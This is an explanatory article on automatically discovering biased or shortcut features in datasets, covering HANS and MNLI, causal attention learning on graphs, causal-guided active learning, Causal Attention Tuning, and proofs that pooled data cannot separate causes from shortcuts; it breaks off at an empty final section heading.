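# Automatic discovery of biased features in datasets: causal attention learning, causal-guided active learning and their limits

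## What a biased feature is, and two methods that share the initials CAL

A machine learning model learns a task from a dataset of examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer. Training adjusts the model to give more correct answers on these examples, so it can do well by relying on a property that accompanies the correct answer in that dataset but does not determine it. Researchers call such a property a biased feature, a shortcut or a spurious feature. A model that depends on one may fail on other data where the association no longer holds. Researchers have mostly found biased features by hand, guessing at a likely one and then building a test for it, whereas automatic discovery uses a program to search for them.

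A well-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" (it follows) whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. That rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

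The training data favored the overlap rule. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which the rule succeeds and 261 in which it fails. The rule is therefore right about 89 percent of the time when it applies, although "entailment" is the correct answer for only about a third of the whole dataset. The 261 exceptions may teach a model little, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model could get those 133 right by adding a second crude rule about negation.

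To test the suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which overlap and two related rules fail half the time. They tested four models that had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, while guessing would give 50 percent. BERT got every pair wrong that only swaps subject and object. Difficulty does not explain these results, because crowdworkers, who also found HANS harder than MNLI, were about as accurate on the pairs where the rules fail (77 percent) as on the others (75 percent). When the team added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the same models mostly did very well, so much of the failure came from what they had learned from MNLI. Larger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal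 Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on a mixture of tasks that included MNLI. It then scored 84.3 percent on MNLI and 69.4 percent on HANS.

### Non-predictive, causal and biased features

Sun and colleagues sort the features of a dataset into three kinds. A non-predictive feature does not help predict the answer; whether a premise mentions a lawyer or a banker is presumably of this kind. A causal feature determines the answer, as the meaning of the two sentences does in natural language inference. A biased feature, such as word overlap, helps predict the answer but does not determine it. Their own example of a biased feature is the word "not", which in many datasets appears more often in sentences with negative sentiment, although positive sentences can contain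 it too. When the data change, a causal feature stays predictive, while a biased feature can become less useful or even lead to the wrong answer.

Whether a feature is biased depends on the task as well as the data. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour and digit almost always went together. A network trained to identify the digit learned to rely on colour. On test images where the two varied independently, it reached 50.3 percent accuracy, against 96.4 percent for a network whose training images had no such link. When the task was instead to identify the colour, with the digit as the biased feature, the link barely affected accuracy (99.97 percent with it, 100 percent without). The association was equally strong in both tasks, but it did harm only where the biased feature was easier to learn than the causal one. Nam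 and colleagues call the harmful case "malignant" and the harmless one "benign".

"Bias" here means a systematic statistical dependence between a feature and the answer, which may or may not be unfair to anyone. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, observe that papers often use the word for different things. They place gender in automated hiring and negation words in sentence pairs under the same definition, though the first threatens fairness and the second threatens only the model's accuracy on new data. A real dependence can also mislead. Hearing trouble is more common among older people, as Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *BBQ*, but a text that mentions one older and one younger person, with no information about their hearing, gives no grounds for naming the older one as hard of hearing.

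### What "without manual labels" means

A bias label records which biased feature an example contains, whereas an ordinary label gives the correct answer. *Towards Robust Text Classification* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) describes annotating bias labels as costly and not always feasible. For a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic group that each comment mentions. They would also be unable to mark features that nobody had thought of yet.

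Automatic discovery does not need bias labels, so "without manual labels" means that no one marks the biased feature. Most methods still need the correct answers, which often take a good deal of human work and judgment to produce. For example, 387 annotators contributed to MNLI by writing hypotheses and checking one another's labels.

The first methods of this kind, from 2020 and 2021, relied on the fact that networks tend to learn easy patterns early in training. Utama and colleagues showed this by appending a digit to 30 percent of the examples in MNLI, usually a digit that encoded the correct answer. Early in training, BERT reached 100 percent accuracy on test pairs with correct digits and fell to almost zero on pairs with incorrect ones. They therefore trained a copy of the model on a small sample, treated the examples it answered correctly and confidently as probably biased, and gave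 those examples less weight when training the main model. Learning from Failure (Nam and colleagues) trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss function that emphasizes easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplified the idea by training a model for a limited number of steps, collecting the training examples it got wrong, and training a new model on data in which those examples were repeated many times. All three methods produce a more robust model and, as a by-product, a list of examples or weights, but they don't describe what the listed examples have in common.

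A reader could not easily work out that description from the list. On MNLI, ordinary training does worst on the group of neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. These pairs make up 2.2 percent of the errors that Just Train Twice collects, about twice their share of the training data. That may be enough to improve the second model, but a person reading the errors would hardly notice the negation words. Just Train Twice still needs some bias labels, on a small validation set that researchers use to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group in a set of bird photographs fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent. They concede that the practitioner must already know about the spurious correlation to define the groups.

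### Two methods called CAL

Two later methods produce something more informative than a list, and their inventors abbreviated both as CAL.

*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced causal attention learning for graphs, which are structures made of nodes and edges, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. The method produces an attention mask, which gives each node and edge a number between 0 and 1 estimating how far it belongs to the causal part of the graph rather than the shortcut. In the paper's example, the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The causal feature is a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, while carbon rings merely happen to be common among the mutagenic molecules in the training data. A successful mask gives high values to the nitrogen-oxygen group and low values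 to the carbon rings. The mask doesn't name these features, so a chemist still has to recognise what the highlighted atoms are.

Causal-guided active learning, introduced in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024), works on text. It selects examples on which a language model appears to have relied on a bias, then has a language model describe what those examples share. The output is a sentence naming the bias, for instance that a model comparing two responses favours the first. This sentence applies to the dataset in general, whereas a mask applies to a single graph. Anyone can read it and test it on new examples. It can also be plausible but wrong, because the model that writes it is summarising a limited selection.

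Causal-guided active learning is the method reported to fail on open-ended tasks, which have no standard answer to mark an output against. Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original method, left the dialogue dataset LIMA out of their debiasing because, they said, multi-turn conversation has no standard answers and the method cannot induce biased features without them. Du and colleagues had already confined their experiments to datasets with a clear set of possible answers, which let them compare two answers by checking whether the strings matched. The reported failure does not apply to causal attention learning, which learns from graphs that each have a class label.

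### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in the evidence on these methods and their successors. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English, labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. HANS has 30,000 template-made pairs for testing models trained on MNLI. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is for testing paraphrase models. Its 108,463 pairs share most of their words, but only some have the same meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" does not mean the same as "flights from Florida to New York".

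Two others concern stereotypes. BBQ, from Parrish and colleagues, contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social dimensions, among them age, religion and disability. Some questions can be answered from the text, and for the rest the correct choice is "not known" or an equivalent. UNQOVER, from *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020), covers gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion with questions that can never be answered from the text. In one example, a model reads only that John got off a flight to visit Mary and has to answer who was a senator. If the model consistently prefers either person across many such questions, that points to a stereotype.

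The remaining two come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, for which people also compared different chatbots' responses. Most of the questions in both are open-ended, but Du and colleagues could still use them because they had the language model pick the better of two responses, with the human votes as the standard answer.

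### Three questions about a discovered feature

When a method highlights part of a graph or names a bias in a sentence, the model may not actually use that feature. A feature can predict the answer throughout a dataset without affecting the model, as the digits did when Nam and colleagues trained a network to name colours. Changing the feature while holding the rest fixed gives better evidence of whether the model uses it. Zheng and colleagues gave language models two similar responses to compare, then swapped their order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8 percent; Claude-v1 favoured whichever response came first in 75 percent. This is a hard test because the responses were close in quality, but the results leave little doubt that position influenced the verdicts.

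Using position to judge two responses is clearly a mistake, since their order has no connection with their quality. Length is less clear, because a longer response may also be more complete. Zheng and colleagues separated length from completeness by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 8.7 percent of the time. Preferring the padded version is an error, but the experiment does not show that every preference for a longer answer is one. Judging other cases requires someone to decide what the task is supposed to reward.

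A method's output doesn't show which biased features it missed, so researchers can't tell from a list of findings how complete it is. They can estimate the misses only on data whose biases they already know, either because others have documented them, like the stereotypes in BBQ, or because they planted them, as Utama and colleagues did with their digits. A method that finds all of these may still miss kinds of bias that nobody thought to document or plant.

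## Causal attention learning on graphs

In graph classification, a model assigns a whole graph to a class, such as a molecule to "mutagenic" or "non-mutagenic". The usual model is a graph neural network, which represents each node by a vector of numbers and updates these vectors in rounds. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) describes a common design in which each round combines a node's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. After three rounds, an atom's vector carries information from up to three bonds away. A readout step then pools the node vectors into one vector for the graph, and a classifier converts that vector into a probability for each class.

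Most of a molecule is irrelevant to any one property, so many of these networks include attention, learned weights that make some nodes or edges count more than others. In the mutagenicity example of Sui and colleagues, attention should go to the nitro group (nitrogen and oxygen), but the network is trained only to predict the right class, so it can learn any weighting that lowers its error. Attention to the carbon rings also lowers the error. The network then misclassifies harmless molecules that have carbon rings, and its attention weights, which might have served as an explanation, highlight the wrong atoms.

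### Precursors in images and language

Two methods from 2021 had addressed the same problem in other kinds of data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, describe a classifier trained on photographs in which most birds stand on the ground. The classifier learns to attend to the ground, which does no harm until it is given a photograph of a bear on the ground and labels it a bird. One remedy is to divide the training photographs by background and keep only the features that predict the class within every division. This requires background labels, and it fails when some combinations of class and background don't exist, such as fish in the sky. Merging backgrounds into coarser groups can remove useful features too. In one such grouping, all the birds in the sky group had their wings spread, so training discarded the wing along with the sky.

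CaaM divides the data itself. It computes two attention maps, each emphasising what the other plays down. One map must support good predictions in every division of the data, while the other captures context such as the background. The algorithm repeatedly redraws the divisions to make predictions from the context map as unstable as possible, then trains the first map on the new divisions. On test images with boxes drawn around the objects, the share of attention inside the boxes rose from 69.73 to 78.37 percent for a convolutional network, but only from 55.36 to 58.83 percent for a vision transformer. CaaM still had trouble with pictures of two bears, or of people beside horses.

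*Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deals with captioning images and answering questions about them. The training data had many captions of the form "person riding horse", so a model could learn to produce "riding" whenever an image showed a person and a horse, even if the person was driving a carriage. The paper's method, CATT, adds a second attention step that draws on features collected from the whole training set. The model therefore sees a man with a bike or a mirror as well as with the snowboard that usually accompanies men in the captions. CATT raised the accuracy of gender words in one captioning model from 82 to 92 percent.

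Causal attention learning also uses both ideas, the complementary maps and the mixing in of material from other examples. CATT relies on a formula from causal theory called front-door adjustment, which splits the effect into two steps (from the image to the selected regions, and from those regions to the answer) and needs no knowledge of the confounder, the hidden common cause behind a misleading correlation. CaaM and Sui and colleagues instead use backdoor adjustment, which requires dividing the data according to the confounder.

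### The causal diagram and the backdoor adjustment

Sui and colleagues begin with a diagram of five variables: the graph G, its causal feature C, its shortcut feature S, the representation R that the network computes, and the prediction Y. Arrows run from G to C and S because both features come with the graph, from C and S to R because the network builds its representation from both, and from R to Y. The causal feature can thus influence the prediction along the path C → R → Y. C and Y are also connected by C ← G → S → R → Y, which is a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into C. This path means that C and Y can be correlated even when the network doesn't use C. For example, if nitro groups and carbon rings tend to occur in the same molecules, a network that responds only to the rings will appear to respond to nitro groups.

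They call S the confounder, although S does not cause C in their diagram. It lies on the backdoor path, and holding it fixed is enough to block that path. Backdoor adjustment does this arithmetically:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

The left side is the probability of class Y when someone sets the causal feature to C from outside, which the notation do(C) distinguishes from merely observing C. On the right, the sum runs over every shortcut feature s in the data. P(Y | C, s) is the probability of the class given the causal feature and that shortcut, and P(s) is the share of all graphs that have the shortcut. The ordinary probability P(Y | C) is the same sum with each term weighted by P(s | C), the share of the shortcut among graphs with that causal feature, instead of P(s). Sui and colleagues reason that setting C from outside changes neither the overall shares of the shortcuts nor how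 Y depends on a given C and s, but makes C independent of the shortcut feature S, so P(s | C) becomes P(s).

The dataset built for testing has 8,000 graphs in four equal classes, each named after the small pattern of nodes its graphs contain: House, Cycle, Grid or Diamond. The pattern is attached to a random node of a much larger base graph, which is either a tree or a network in which a few nodes have very many links. The task is to identify the pattern, and the base graph is the possible shortcut. The bias level is the share of House graphs that have a tree as their base. In each of the other three classes, the share of graphs with a tree base is one minus the bias level.

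At a bias level of 0.9, 1,800 of the 2,000 House graphs contain a tree, as do 200 of the 2,000 graphs in each of the other three classes. Of the 2,400 graphs with a tree, 75 percent are therefore House graphs, compared with 25 percent in an unbiased dataset. Trees make up 30 percent of the 8,000 bases, so the adjusted formula weights the tree case at 0.3 for all four patterns, whereas P(Y | C) weights it at 0.9 for House and 0.1 for the others. After this reweighting, a graph with a tree is a House graph with probability 0.25, so the tree is no longer informative. At a bias level of 0.1, it is the other base that indicates "House" with probability 0.75.

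### From the formula to a trained network

Outside such a dataset, nobody has a list of the shortcuts to sum over. A program also can't simply replace the ring in one molecule with part of another, because some atoms may end up with a number of bonds they can't form. Sui and colleagues therefore use attention to estimate the causal and shortcut parts of each graph, then recombine them as vectors.

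A graph neural network first computes a vector for every node. A small additional network takes each node's vector and outputs a causal score and a shortcut score, which sum to one. A second one does the same for every edge, using the vectors of the two nodes that the edge joins. Weighting the graph by each set of scores gives two copies of it, one causal and one shortcut. Separate layers then turn each copy into a single vector.

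Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_sup + λ₁ L_unif + λ₂ L_caus

The supervised loss, L_sup, penalises wrong predictions made from the causal vector alone. The uniform loss, L_unif, penalises predictions from the shortcut vector that depart from equal probabilities for all classes, which means 25 percent for each pattern in the test dataset. The intervention loss, L_caus, comes from the backdoor adjustment. The program shuffles the graphs in a training batch to give each one a random partner, then adds each graph's causal vector to its partner's shortcut vector. From this sum, a third classifier predicts the class of the graph that supplied the causal vector. Because partners are chosen regardless of class, shortcuts appear in these sums at roughly their overall frequency in the batch, which corresponds to P(s) in the formula. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ weight L_unif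 and L_caus respectively. After training, the model predicts from the causal part only.

None of these losses distinguishes causal features from other predictive ones. The supervised loss rewards any predictive feature in the causal part, including a tree. The uniform loss, if it works as intended, drives every predictive feature out of the shortcut part, including a tree. It can also reach its minimum without separating anything, if the shortcut classifier learns to output 25 percent for every class regardless of its input. Random pairing makes a borrowed tree useless for prediction, but it doesn't penalise a tree in the graph's own causal part.

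The test dataset favours the right answer because the pattern always identifies the class, while the base predicts it poorly. At bias level 0.9, a classifier using only the base could reach at most 45 percent accuracy on the training distribution. When a shortcut predicts nearly as well as the cause, the losses do little to favour the cause, and a proof shows that data of this kind cannot guarantee the right split.

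It is also unclear from the losses why the causal mask should not cover the whole graph. Sui and colleagues answer that the causal part shares more information with the label than the full graph does, because the rest is largely noise. This cannot be literally true, since the full graph includes the causal part and so carries at least as much information about the label. They need only the weaker claim, which is plausible, that a network learns more easily from the causal part alone.

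### Results on the synthetic graphs

Sui and colleagues trained on data at each bias level and tested on graphs without the bias. They added their method to three standard graph neural networks, GCN, GIN and GAT, the last of which already has attention on its edges. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without and with causal attention learning.

| Network | Bias level 0.1 | Unbiased (0.5) | Bias level 0.9 |
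|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.94 → 89.38 | 90.94 → 95.12 | 86.00 → 93.31 |
| GIN | 87.50 → 93.19 | 96.74 → 96.94 | 89.62 → 95.25 |
| GAT | 84.62 → 92.44 | 92.69 → 96.66 | 87.62 → 92.56 |

GIN gives the clearest evidence that causal attention learning counters shortcuts. The method adds 5.69 points of accuracy at bias level 0.1 and 5.63 at 0.9, but only 0.20 on unbiased data. With GCN, accuracy rises by more than four points even on unbiased data, so some of GCN's gain is unrelated to shortcuts. At bias level 0.1, the bias lowers GCN's accuracy by 6.0 points without the method and still by 5.7 with it. At 0.9, the method reduces this drop from 4.9 to 1.8 points.

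Ordinary attention did not protect against the bias. SuperGAT, another attention network, scored 96.06 percent when trained on unbiased data and 82.81 percent at bias level 0.9, a fall of 13 points, compared with about 5 for plain GCN. GIN with causal attention learning did about as well as two methods that need annotations of the base graph for training, which Sui and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

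The pattern of mistakes confirms that the tree caused much of this. When a GCN trained on biased data misclassified a graph containing a tree, it mostly predicted "House", which it hardly ever did when it misclassified a graph with the other base. Causal attention learning made the errors on tree graphs much less concentrated.

The ablations, which removed one component at a time, support the random pairing. When the researchers added each causal vector to its own graph's shortcut vector instead of a partner's, accuracy dropped severely but stayed above that of plain GCN. Fixing all node scores at 0.5 reduced accuracy more than fixing all edge scores at 0.5, and either kind of attention alone still beat plain GCN.

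The method is sensitive to λ₂, the weight on the intervention loss. When each weight was varied with the other held at 0.5, λ₁ worked well from about 0.3 to 0.7, while λ₂ worked best from 0.3 to 0.5, with performance declining strongly between 0.5 and 0.8. Sui and colleagues advise setting λ₂ with care, but this is hard for someone who does not know the shortcut, because it requires data in which the shortcut fails. Their validation set has the same bias level as the training set, so a model that used the tree would do well on it. Liu and colleagues found a similar difficulty with Just Train Twice when they chose its settings by average accuracy.

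### Results on real graphs

Sui and colleagues also used eight established datasets. Three come from biology, including MUTAG, which has 188 molecules. Three describe social networks, and the last two are the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, with each image converted into a graph of small patches. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of neural network and dataset.

On the six biological and social datasets, the gains lie between 0.33 and 1.44 points. Sui and colleagues trained and tested ten times on each dataset, holding out a different tenth of the data each time, and the standard deviation across the ten folds is nearly always larger than the gain. On MUTAG, GIN went from 89.42 percent (standard deviation 7.40) to 89.91 (8.34). All the changes are improvements, which is some evidence that the method helps. However, the team tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 for each loss weight and reported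 the best settings. The plain networks have no such weights to tune, so this tuning alone could produce small, consistent gains. Some gains on the image graphs are larger, especially for GCN on MNIST, which improved from 90.49 to 94.58 percent, but GIN gained less than half a point on each image dataset.

The 2022 paper presents these improvements as a sign that shifts between training and test data are widespread in real datasets. Two years later, Sui, Mao and colleagues wrote in *Enhancing Out-of-distribution Generalization on Graphs via Causal Attention Learning* that the commonly used datasets among them show only minimal shifts. They replaced those experiments with ones on datasets constructed to have an evident shift. They also judged the original comparisons insufficient and added 12 more recent methods. The 2022 results on real data are therefore weak evidence that the method avoids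 shortcuts, because those datasets may have contained few shortcuts.

The same follow-up fixes two weaknesses in the method. Random pairing can only draw on shortcuts in the current batch, so the new version keeps a memory bank of shortcut vectors from earlier batches. It also pulls the causal vectors of graphs in the same class towards a typical vector for that class, because they can otherwise differ a lot.

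### Checking and reading the masks

Better accuracy does not show that a mask marks the right nodes, so Sui and colleagues plotted masks for synthetic graphs and MNIST digits. Almost all the high scores fell on the planted pattern in the synthetic graphs and on the digit's patches in MNIST. They judged the plots by eye and gave no overall score like the one Wang and colleagues computed from boxes around objects.

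The synthetic graphs are a more informative test than the MNIST images because the mask has to select the pattern over a base that also predicts the class. The blank background of an MNIST image provides little information about the digit, so a mask that selects the digit shows only that the method can exclude an irrelevant feature, not a biased one.

There is no such check for real molecules, because someone would have to know which atoms cause the property in each one. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is usually unavailable in real applications, and Jiang and colleagues list its absence among the main difficulties for causal methods on graphs. The 2022 paper uses the nitro group as its motivating example but shows no mask of a molecule. The study that Sui and colleagues cite for this example relates the mutagenicity of aromatic nitro compounds to their hydrophobicity and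 the energies of their electron orbitals, which depend on the whole molecule. If these properties are what matters, no small group of atoms would be the correct thing to highlight.

Even when the mask is accurate, a person has to compare many molecules before concluding that nitro groups matter. The shortcut is even harder to find, because the shortcut mask mixes biased features with irrelevant ones. Each node's two scores sum to one, so the shortcut mask includes everything that the causal mask leaves out. A carbon ring that misleads the network and a stray atom that has no effect can receive the same high shortcut score. If the method fails and puts the rings in the causal part, nothing in the mask shows the mistake. A chemist who knows about nitro groups might notice it, but in a less familiar area the shortcut would look like a real finding.

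### Causal Attention Tuning

Causal Attention Tuning (*CAT*; Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies attention correction to large language models. When such a model produces the next token (a word or piece of a word), attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets. *CAT* adds a training signal that indicates which earlier tokens should matter. People supply this information, whereas causal attention learning tries to work it out from the data.

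For each task, an expert writes a few examples that link important words to the earlier words on which they depend. One such example is a sum in which William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, where the expert links the answer, 43, to "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". An assistant language model follows these examples to annotate the rest of the training data, and a program converts its annotations into a matrix with a 1 wherever one token depends on another. During training, the method averages the model's attention over all its layers and attention heads. For each token i with marked causes it computes Cᵢ, the average attention to the marked tokens, and Nᵢ, the average attention to the remaining ones. It then adds this penalty to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

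L_attn = Σᵢ max(0, α − Cᵢ/Nᵢ)

The penalty disappears once the ratio reaches the threshold α. Han and colleagues found that values of α between 0.05 and 0.35 generally worked best, so a marked token often needs only a fraction of the average attention the other tokens receive. The penalty keeps the model from neglecting the marked tokens without forcing it to concentrate on them. Setting α too high hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to a conflict with what the model had learned before. The penalty's weight shrinks with every pass through the data.

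The Spurious Token Game tests the method by having a model predict a fictional person's cancer risk from eight numbers. Only smoking, weight and exercise determine the answer. In the training data, clothing size always equals weight, the yellow-fingers score is a fixed multiple of smoking, and the hormone score is a fixed multiple of exercise. Room size and a gene are irrelevant. In the shifted test data, all of these vary independently.

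With 800 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.5 percent on the shifted test after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.5 percent with Causal Attention Tuning. This gain was unusually large; with 400 examples the same model went from 86.25 to 89 percent, and with 1,600 from 88.25 to 89.25. On a harder version of the game with 14 variables, Causal Attention Tuning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 25.4 to 55.9 percent when training adjusted all the model's weights, but only from 38.7 to 46.1 percent with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Across all models and versions of the game, the average gain on shifted data was 7.56 points.

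Gains on ordinary arithmetic and reasoning datasets were smaller, averaging 1.56 points, and 3 of the 35 comparisons showed losses. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much cheaper ChatGLM-4-air as the assistant on one dataset and found little difference.

The researchers know the causes in the game because they wrote the rule that generates the answers, and hardly anyone would dispute which numbers matter in school arithmetic. The experiments therefore show that a language model can benefit from being told the right causes. They don't test how well annotation would work where experts disagree or are wrong, as they might be about a molecule. If the expert and the assistant both mistook a biased feature for a cause, the model would be trained to give that feature extra attention. Han and colleagues warn that well-intentioned experts could introduce biases absent from the training data,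 and that someone malicious could do so on purpose.

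## Why unlabelled data alone cannot separate a shortcut from a cause

"Unlabelled" data here have correct answers but no bias labels or record of where each example came from. Any predictive feature can lower the losses that causal attention learning uses, whether or not it causes the answer. A better-designed loss would not solve this problem, because two situations can produce exactly the same data even when different features determine the answer.

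### A counterexample with two features

Suppose each example has a yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally common, and two yes-or-no features, A and B. A feature matches when it equals the answer. The examples come from two environments of equal size, such as two laboratories. An environment is a portion of the data within which the link between a biased feature and the answer has a fixed strength. A is the causal feature. It matches in 90 percent of examples in both environments, and its mismatches come from random noise in the answers. B is the biased feature, and it matches in 80 percent of examples in the first environment and 100 percent in the second. Among examples with the same answer in the same environment, A and B are independent, so the share in which both match is the product of their match rates.

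| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Only A matches | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Only B matches | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Neither matches | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

If A and B swap roles, B matches in 90 percent of examples in both environments, while A matches in 80 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second. The two middle rows trade places within each environment, but the pooled column stays the same. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore cannot distinguish the two situations. If it always picks A, it is right in one and wrong in the other, and if it picks at random, it is wrong half the time in both. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the same four frequencies.

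The choice of feature matters when the model is used on new data. If the unstable feature matches the label in only 10 percent of the new examples, a model that relies on it will be 10 percent accurate, while one that relies on the stable feature will still be 90 percent accurate. With environment labels, counting the matches in each environment would have shown which feature was stable.

### Proofs for general data and for graphs

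Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the difficulty is general. They define the causal features as the direct causes of the answer and consider data pooled from several environments, with only inputs and answers visible. For any such distribution, a different process could have generated the same data, with a different set of causal features that includes some of the original shortcuts. The theorem allows almost any generating process, so a method might still succeed under narrower assumptions.

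An example from Lin and colleagues shows that the two features need not be equally predictive. In the pooled data, one feature matches the answer 75 percent of the time and the other 85 percent. Either the first is stable and the second varies between 80 and 90 percent, or the second is stable and the first varies between 70 and 80 percent. Lin and colleagues built both versions from images of handwritten digits, with shape as the first feature and colour as the second. In the test images, the shortcut matched the answer only 10 percent of the time.

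| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL trains a biased model, then uses its errors to guess the environments. When shape was the cause, EIIL did as well as invariant risk minimisation, which uses the true environments to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. When colour was the cause, EIIL still relied on shape and failed. The version with shape as the cause is a standard benchmark, and anyone who tested EIIL only on that version might have concluded that it could find causes without environment labels.

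Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved a similar result for graphs made of a causal piece and a shortcut piece. In their example, the causal piece mismatches the class in 20 percent of graphs, while the shortcut piece mismatches it in 10 percent of graphs in one environment and 30 percent in the other. When the environments are pooled, each piece mismatches the class in 20 percent of graphs, so any algorithm must fail either on this dataset or on one where the two pieces swap roles.

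They then propose two conditions that make learning feasible. Variation sufficiency requires that every shortcut's link to the class differs between at least two training environments, while the cause's link stays the same. If B had matched in 90 percent of examples in both laboratories, even environment labels would not have exposed it. Variation consistency requires that the cause and the shortcut are never equally strongly related to the class in any training environment. This is intended to ensure that the same one is stronger in every environment, which excludes cases where the order reverses and pooling produces a tie.

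Variation consistency does not resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it resolves this one too. The shortcut is stronger than the cause in both environments when shape is the cause (80 and 90 percent against 75), and weaker in both when colour is the cause (80 and 70 percent against 85). Both versions satisfy both conditions and have identical pooled data, so telling them apart also requires knowing whether the cause or the shortcut is the stronger feature.

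There is no general rule for telling a shortcut from a cause. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) shows that when a shortcut depends on the answer, it can carry more information about the answer than the cause does, or less, or the same amount. The shortcut is the better predictor if the link from cause to answer is very noisy and the link from answer to shortcut has little noise. Among other objectives, the paper's method maximises the information about the answer that its estimates of the causal and shortcut parts share. Swapping the two parts leaves this shared information unchanged, so that objective alone cannot determine which one is the cause.

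### The losses of causal attention learning

The pooled two-feature data let us calculate what the three losses of causal attention learning favour. We deduce this from Sui and colleagues' formulas, not from an experiment. The calculation assumes that each classifier predicts as well as its input allows, and it uses natural logarithms.

| Content of the causal part | Supervised loss | Uniform loss | Intervention loss |
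|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.325 |
| B only | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.325 |
| A and B | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |

The first two rows are identical, so the losses cannot distinguish A from B. All three losses are lowest when both features are in the causal part, because A and B together predict better than either alone and nothing predictive is left in the shortcut part. If B's match rate later dropped to 10 percent, a classifier that weighted A and B equally would be right only half the time.

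The supervised and intervention losses favour combining the shortcut with the cause unless the shortcut adds no predictive information beyond what the cause provides, as in Sui and colleagues' synthetic graphs. Even then, adding the shortcut, a tree, to the causal part does not increase either loss.

The causal diagram does not determine which feature is C and which is S, because exchanging the two leaves it unchanged. Backdoor adjustment can remove the influence of S only after something else has established which feature is S.

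Random pairing may still help during training. While a shortcut is spread over both parts, the portion taken from another graph often conflicts with the graph's own portion, which makes the shortcut harder to learn from. Training can end this interference equally well by removing the shortcut from the causal part or by moving all of it there.

Recombination can make the bias worse if the network starts with the wrong split. Chen and colleagues prove this for two related methods that build new graphs from estimated parts. They consider data in which the cause matches the class in 75 percent of graphs and the shortcut matches it in 85 percent on average. A method that mistakes each for the other keeps the shortcut with its original class and distributes the causes at random. In the new graphs, the shortcut still matches the class in 85 percent of cases, but the cause matches it in only 50 percent,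 no better than chance. Causal attention learning recombines vectors instead of graphs, but the same arithmetic should apply.

Chen and colleagues also tested causal attention learning itself on three-class graphs in which they controlled the strength of both links. The test graphs had no link between shortcut and class.

| Strength of cause / shortcut | Ordinary training | Causal attention learning |
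|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.33 | 76.98 |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 75.65 | 62.95 |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 51.37 | 51.57 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.73 | 46.23 |

The results for causal attention learning have standard deviations of 4 to 9 points, so its small gain in the last row is not convincing. When the shortcut is the stronger feature, the method fails about as badly as ordinary training, as expected from its losses. The drop at 0.8 and 0.7 is more surprising because the cause is the stronger feature there, and the losses alone do not explain the drop.

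### Environment labels

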